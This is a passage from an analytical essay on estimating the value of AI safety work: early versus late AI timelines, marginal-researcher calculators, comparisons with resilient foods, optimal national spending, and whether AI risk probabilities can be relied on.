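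Ord based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Cotton-Barratt objects that a median hides the early cases. Future researchers can work on AI that arrives in 2060, but only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon. Ord's tenfold penalty also affects the comparison less than it might seem to, because it applies to direct work on both cases. If work on late AI has a tenth of its eventual relevance, the median answer of 1.5 means work on early AI has only 15%.

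The disagreement depends partly on how quickly field-building produces results. Cotton-Barratt wrote that it could take decades. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) recalls meeting the political scientist Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was still trying to found the field of "AI governance", which Ord says now has hundreds of practitioners. On that evidence, building a field in 2015 was also a way to prepare for AI arriving before 2035.

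### The follow-up grant

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, recommended a grant of $119,670 for Cotton-Barratt to develop the model. The institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes his plan to estimate the inputs that his colleagues had guessed. He would take the timing of AI from existing forecasts and measure nearsightedness by checking how well people in the past predicted the right responses to coming problems. Expert surveys would supply other inputs. The project would combine the inputs into a joint probability distribution and recommend what the field should fund.

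The reported results are much more modest. In *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, Kumar (2016) reports that Cotton-Barratt presented new ideas at a one-day workshop in Oxford in June 2016 and developed informal models of the inputs likely to matter most. He had also decided that the model should separate futures in which a single actor uses AI to gain a decisive advantage from those in which nobody does. With Ord and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, he drafted three outlines for a new research centre at the Future of Humanity Institute. Kumar lists neither the joint distribution nor the historical study of nearsightedness. The historical study would have been the most useful part, because forecasts of AI's arrival already existed but measurements of nearsightedness did not.

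An interview for the institute, *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, adds that Max Dalton, who had also worked on the disease estimates, built a model of how money and people turn into progress on safety. In it, Cotton-Barratt warned that work for distant scenarios might prove "completely confused". The article's example is a researcher who spends years making deep neural networks safe, only for general AI to arrive on an entirely different architecture. This has not happened so far. Today's leading systems are deep neural networks, although they use the transformer, a design introduced in 2017. Someone studying neural networks in 2015 had therefore chosen the right family of systems but could not have known the particular design.

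### The probability ratio in 2026

About nine years of the early window remain. By a loose standard, the early case may already have happened, since Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that current frontier AI should count as artificial general intelligence. Most forecasters use a stricter standard.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. To count as general AI, a system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If this happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will be in 2039 or earlier, and their median date was 2050. Superforecasters,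 people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much faster progress, with AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. His median estimate for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), and he put the chance of a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration in AI research within three years at 10 to 20%. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put that chance above 50%, which by itself would make early AI more likely than late AI.

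None of these forecasts gives a probability for 2035, so the table below uses rough estimates based on them. It assumes a 90% chance that AI arrives by 2085 and keeps the 2015 medians for everything except probability. The panel's figure comes from spreading its first 25% of probability evenly over the years to 2039. The figures for Erdil and Patel are guesses that fit their stated dates.

| Forecast | Assumed chance by 2035 | Probability ratio | Direct-work result | Growth result |
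|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, 2015 | – | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 17% | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Erdil | 35% | 0.64 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Patel | 75% | 5 | 75 | 15 |

The panel's ratio is almost the same as in 2015, but more than half of the early window has passed without AI reaching that window's milestone. If the 20 years started in 2026 instead, the panel's ratio would be about 0.7. The panel's milestone is also stricter than "roughly human-level", which makes its dates later. With Erdil's or Patel's dates, early work is the better choice under both models, so the choice no longer depends on which model is used.

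The other inputs have probably changed too. Ord, whose median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, thinks governments and academics should prepare more for early AI. But he believes people already working on the problem are hedging strongly against early AI, and may even be betting on it. The 2015 median estimate was that three times as much past work had gone into late AI as into early AI. If that ratio is reversed, the panel's growth result falls from 0.7 to about 0.08, and even Patel's falls to 1.7.

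Ord also finds that the risk of running out of time is a weaker argument against slow projects than people assume. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He acknowledges that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours direct work today and can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

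One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Broad Timelines* replied that most people should still concentrate on early AI. The commenter argued that early scenarios are more dangerous and easier to plan for, and that work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late AI transfers less well. Cotton-Barratt's models leave out this transfer. If both kinds of work were equally effective in their intended cases, and work aimed at early AI kept half its value when AI came late, it would be worth at least half as much as work aimed at late AI, even with no chance of early AI.

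## Estimating what one more AI safety researcher achieves

Deciding whether to work on AI safety at all takes more than knowing whether early or late AI deserves more work. In 2015 Daniel Dewey, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, told Cotton-Barratt that he had no good way to estimate the chance that joining the field would avert an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt had a rough method, based on his comparison of early and late AI, but had never spelled it out. Cotton-Barratt did most of the reasoning and writing, and Dewey helped program an interactive calculator. They put it on the Global Priorities Project's website so that people could enter their own guesses.

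### The calculator

The calculator asks for the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do. It then asks how many people will be working on safety by the time somebody develops the dangerous systems, and what share of the bad outcomes the field would avert if it did twice as much work. The calculation amounts to:

chance that one more researcher averts a catastrophe ≈ risk × share averted by doubling ÷ size of the field

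Suppose the remaining risk is 5%, the field will have 10,000 people, and doubling its work would avert 10% of the bad outcomes. Another 10,000 people would then lower the risk by half a percentage point, so each would have a 1 in 2 million chance of averting a catastrophe.

This is an average over all the added people. Under logarithmic returns, the first person added achieves about 1.44 (1/ln 2) times the average, which raises the chance to about 1 in 1.4 million. This correction is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Cotton-Barratt and Dewey expected the answer to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude.

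The first input is the risk that would remain after the safety work people will do anyway. If the risk would be 20% without any safety work and 5% with that work, the right figure is 5%. Entering 20% would credit the new researcher with removing risk that others will remove, and would make the answer four times too high.

### The 1-in-10-billion benchmark

One can judge whether a chance like 1 in 2 million is large by multiplying it by the number of lives at stake. With 8 billion people alive, the result is 4,000 expected lives saved over a career, not counting future people. Cotton-Barratt and Dewey thought this calculation was a worthwhile check, but they proposed a different benchmark. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future. If a career in AI safety has much less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe, a person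 can probably find a better use for their share of that influence.

Very few plausible inputs would make the career fail this test. The worked example passes by a factor of 5,000. With the other two inputs unchanged, the career would fail the test only if the risk from AI were below 0.001%, or if doubling the field averted less than 0.002% of the bad outcomes.

The benchmark is also too low for most people who would use the calculator, because influence over the future is very unequal. If a million people hold half of that influence, their average share is 1 in 2 million, and the career in the example only just matches what such a person could expect to achieve elsewhere. Someone with the education and freedom to become an AI safety researcher may well belong to that million. The benchmark can therefore rule out hopeless careers, but beating it doesn't show that a career is better than working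 on pandemics or nuclear war.

### Objections to the inputs

One early user complained of now being confused about the total risk and the effect of doubling the field instead of the original question. The reply was that both are still hard to guess, but that a plausible range for each is much easier to intuit than one for the original question. The user agreed that this was a real improvement. The improvement is bigger for some inputs than for others, because people can count researchers and survey experts about the risk, but nobody has observed how doubling the field changes the risk.

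Another user argued that work done now is worth more per person than work done near the end, and that the final size of the field may not be very informative, because some research has to be done in sequence. If a research programme has ten consecutive stages that each take a year, hiring thousands of people in the tenth year won't make up for a late start. The calculator's developers acknowledged that it leaves out both this constraint and the influence of early researchers on a field's direction. They guessed that the error is less than a factor of ten, because anything that makes the field larger at the end probably makes it larger earlier too. Nearsightedness has the opposite effect, making early work less useful.

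The calculator also assumes that safety work helps. Critics of later, similar estimates object that safety research may have sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell, and that early warnings about AI may have encouraged people to found the companies now building it. If there is a 90% chance that doubling the field lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises it by the same amount, the expected reduction is 8%, so the estimate falls by only a fifth. A model by Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares causes, is more pessimistic by default. It assumes that a small alignment project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 30% chance that the effect is harmful. If the good and bad effects were equally large, that 30% would remove 60% of the expected benefit. One critic thought adjusting such numbers mattered less than having a theory of why past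 safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating that harm.

### From researchers to dollars

A donor needs to know the result per dollar, which means dividing the result per researcher by the cost of a researcher. The Oxford Prioritisation Project, a volunteer group with £10,000 to give away, built a model of this kind in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Quant model for AI safety donations* puts the cost of a researcher's whole career at about $1.8 million. At that cost, the worked example implies that $1 billion would lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. In *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, the project's leaders, Sittler and Jacob L, judged that the project's impact had fallen short of their expectations in many areas but that it had produced useful quantitative models.

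David Denkenberger, who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), used the Oxford model to compare the cost-effectiveness of AI safety with that of resilient foods, such as mushrooms and bacteria that feed on natural gas, which could keep people alive if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. In his first comparison, he estimated that once AI safety had received $3 billion, each further dollar would avert between 4 × 10⁻¹³ and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of a catastrophe, with a mean of 8 × 10⁻¹². At the mean rate, another $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.8 percentage points. The first $100 million for resilient foods was on average about three times as cost-effective as AI safety, but the last dollar of it was only half as cost-effective.

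The journal version, by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, treats every input as a range and draws 32,000 combinations from them. It takes two-thirds of its estimate of AI risk from multiplying total existential risk over the next century (16% on average) by AI's share of it (26%), and one-third from a direct estimate (8%). The combined average is about 5.4%. The other inputs for AI safety are:

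| Input | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual size of the field | 90 to 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of bad outcomes averted by doubling the work | 0.1% to 10% | 3% |
| Researchers eventually gained by adding one now | 0.75 to 5 | 2.3 |
| Cost of a researcher's career | $3m to $10m | $6m |

With average inputs, an extra researcher has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. This is more than 20 times better than in the worked example, mainly because the field is assumed to be 20 times smaller. That assumption is out of date, since by one count the field already had about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, although nearly half of them were in non-technical jobs. The 2.3 researchers a newcomer attracts also need salaries, as Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge. Paying all of them would cut the result per dollar by more than half.

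They ran the comparison twice, once with Denkenberger's inputs and a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and once with inputs chosen by his co-author Anders Sandberg. In the table, the ratio is the cost-effectiveness of resilient foods divided by that of AI safety at the $3 billion margin, and the percentage is the probability that resilient foods are the better investment.

| Spending on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
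|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 (98%) | 100 (99%) |
| Average of the full programme | 20 (92%) | 10 (97%) |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 (84%) | 3 or 4 (93%) |

The high ratios for the next dollar come largely from the assumption of logarithmic returns. People had spent less than $1 million directly on preparing resilient foods, compared with the $3 billion assumed for AI safety. If doubling spending did equal good in both fields, the next dollar would do at least 3,000 times as much good in resilient foods as in AI safety. The published ratios of 100 and 400 therefore imply that a doubling does far less good in resilient foods than in AI safety.

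The survey is a weak basis for the rest of the analysis. Only 8 of 32 researchers replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two had co-written the paper. On average, the respondents thought that a disaster destroying about a tenth of the world's food production would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 13%. Sandberg put the loss at 0.03%, more than 400 times lower. His version of the model still favours resilient foods, partly because he expected the preparations to be cheaper and to stay useful for longer, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the survey alone. But the percentages cover only uncertainty about the inputs. Denkenberger and colleagues say their overall confidence is significantly lower because they also doubt the model and whether the far future can be predicted at all.

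### A race and a career calculator

*Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI* (2022) replaces the question about doubling with a model that compares two dates: when somebody builds an AI that would kill everyone, and when somebody solves alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the intended goals). In this model, humanity survives if the solution comes first. One more researcher brings the solution forward slightly, as an extra dollar does in Cotton-Barratt's fusion estimate. This changes the outcome only if the dangerous AI would have arrived between the new solution date and the original one.

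For example, suppose an organisation produces 2% of the progress on alignment and one researcher makes the organisation 1% faster for 30 years. Alignment is then solved about two days sooner. If the chance of a dangerous AI arriving at around that time is 0.5% a year, the researcher has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. The model's author got the same result from different inputs, which included a 13% risk of extinction. In this model, speeding up safety work is valuable only if alignment might be solved at close to the time a dangerous AI arrives. The model also treats alignment as either solved or unsolved, so partial progress counts for nothing.

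In 2026 a first-year university student published a career calculator with deliberately sceptical inputs. The student assumed a 0.75% risk of catastrophe and about 3.6 working years between graduation and the arrival of general AI. Because a beginner produces less than an average researcher, those years count as 1.7 years of an average researcher's work, out of about 15,000 for the whole field. The student also counted only 30% of the contribution, because somebody else would probably take the job. The career was still equivalent to giving $13.6 million to charities recommended by GiveWell.

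Two of the inputs were wrong. The student had attributed the 0.75% risk figure to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Correcting this figure alone would make the career about 33 times as valuable. The student, who had used an AI model to find sources, had also cited a nonexistent January 2026 forecast by the group. The student now endorses the result only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

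A less visible weakness is the figure for how much doubling the field's work would reduce risk. The student described the default as a 5% reduction, but gave it as 7% when answering readers. The student's only stated basis for it was a suggestion of 5 to 10% in a forum comment, and the student acknowledged that nobody has measured the effect.

Converted to the chance that one more person averts a catastrophe, the estimates compare as follows:

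| Estimate | Risk from AI | Chance per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 1 in 2 million |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, average inputs | 5.4% | 1 in 90,000 |
| Race model | 13% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 2026 calculator as published | 0.75% | 1 in 36 million |
| 2026 calculator with the corrected risk | 25% | 1 in 1.1 million |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 1,000, roughly the error that Cotton-Barratt and Dewey expected. All are far above 1 in 10 billion. Most share the same structure, and all rely on guesses about how much safety research helps, so they are not independent evidence.

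### How much a society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks how much a country should spend on reducing the risk. He values an American life at $10 million, as US government agencies do, and in his main case gives no weight to future generations. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

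In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them.

These results are hard to reconcile with the value Jones puts on a life. In the baseline, the spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The March 2025 draft appears to count the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years of cost included, even the first dollar spent in the baseline yields less than 50 cents of benefit, so the optimal spending would be zero.

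Jones also gives a simpler calculation, which assumes that a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The resulting budget is 1.8% of one year's consumption in total, or about 0.18% a year over the decade. For the United States that is still roughly $34 billion a year, so the case for spending much more on safety holds if the assumed effect is right.

The right amount to spend depends heavily on the assumed shape of the returns. Spending nothing can be right in Jones's full model, where the first dollar has a limited effect, but never under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, which make the first dollars in an empty field extremely valuable.

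### Whether the probabilities are usable

All these estimates need a probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no such number can justify a government's decisions. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can use physics and the frequency of small asteroids to estimate the risk from large ones. There are no similar past cases of human extinction caused by AI and no reliable theory of it, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgment.

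Those judgments vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts put the risk at 12% or more, at least 100 times higher than the estimates from the lowest quarter of superforecasters.

A good track record can't show that someone's estimates of tiny risks are accurate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. Someone who is excellent at predicting elections could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000 without anybody noticing.

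One reader replied that if the risk can't be estimated, it is also hard to know that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor state. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. As with fusion, any budget for AI safety, including zero, implies a guess about what the money will achieve.

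Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy and accept that forecasts may help private decision makers, so their argument doesn't rule out using the calculator to choose a career. Their criticism also applies to the better-studied input, which is 5% in the worked example. Replacing it with the superforecasters' 0.38% lowers the answer to 1 in 26 million, and replacing it with 12% raises it to 1 in 830,000. There is no comparable body of forecasts for the effect of doubling the field, which varies a hundredfold in Denkenberger's model alone.

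Another reader raised a problem that affects the calculator more directly. Forecasters can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them, but there is no comparable baseline for AI, because companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them. Cotton-Barratt and Dewey avoid needing one by asking users for the risk that remains after all safety work. But users then have to predict that work before they can guess the risk, and decide which ordinary product development belongs to the field they are imagining doubling.

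### When AI does part of the research

Counting researchers becomes harder once AI systems do some of the work. Suppose the field has 10,000 people and AI does as much safety research as another 90,000. The field then does the work of 100,000 researchers, so somebody who adds one person's work has a 1 in 20 million chance of averting a catastrophe instead of 1 in 2 million.

If each newcomer also directs AI systems that do the work of nine people, and those systems would otherwise have been idle or working on something else, the newcomer adds ten people's work and the chance returns to 1 in 2 million. The cost per researcher must then include the cost of computing. If computing power is scarce and the field would have used it anyway, the newcomer adds only their own work and any improvement they make in how the field uses that computing power.

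The race model has a similar gap because it assumes that progress in AI doesn't speed up progress in safety, an assumption its author calls vastly inaccurate. If AI does most of the alignment research in the last few years before the deadline, a solution might arrive at nearly the same time whether or not one more person had spent the previous decade on it. That person's work would still matter if it determined which problems the AI systems worked on, or whether anyone could check their answers.
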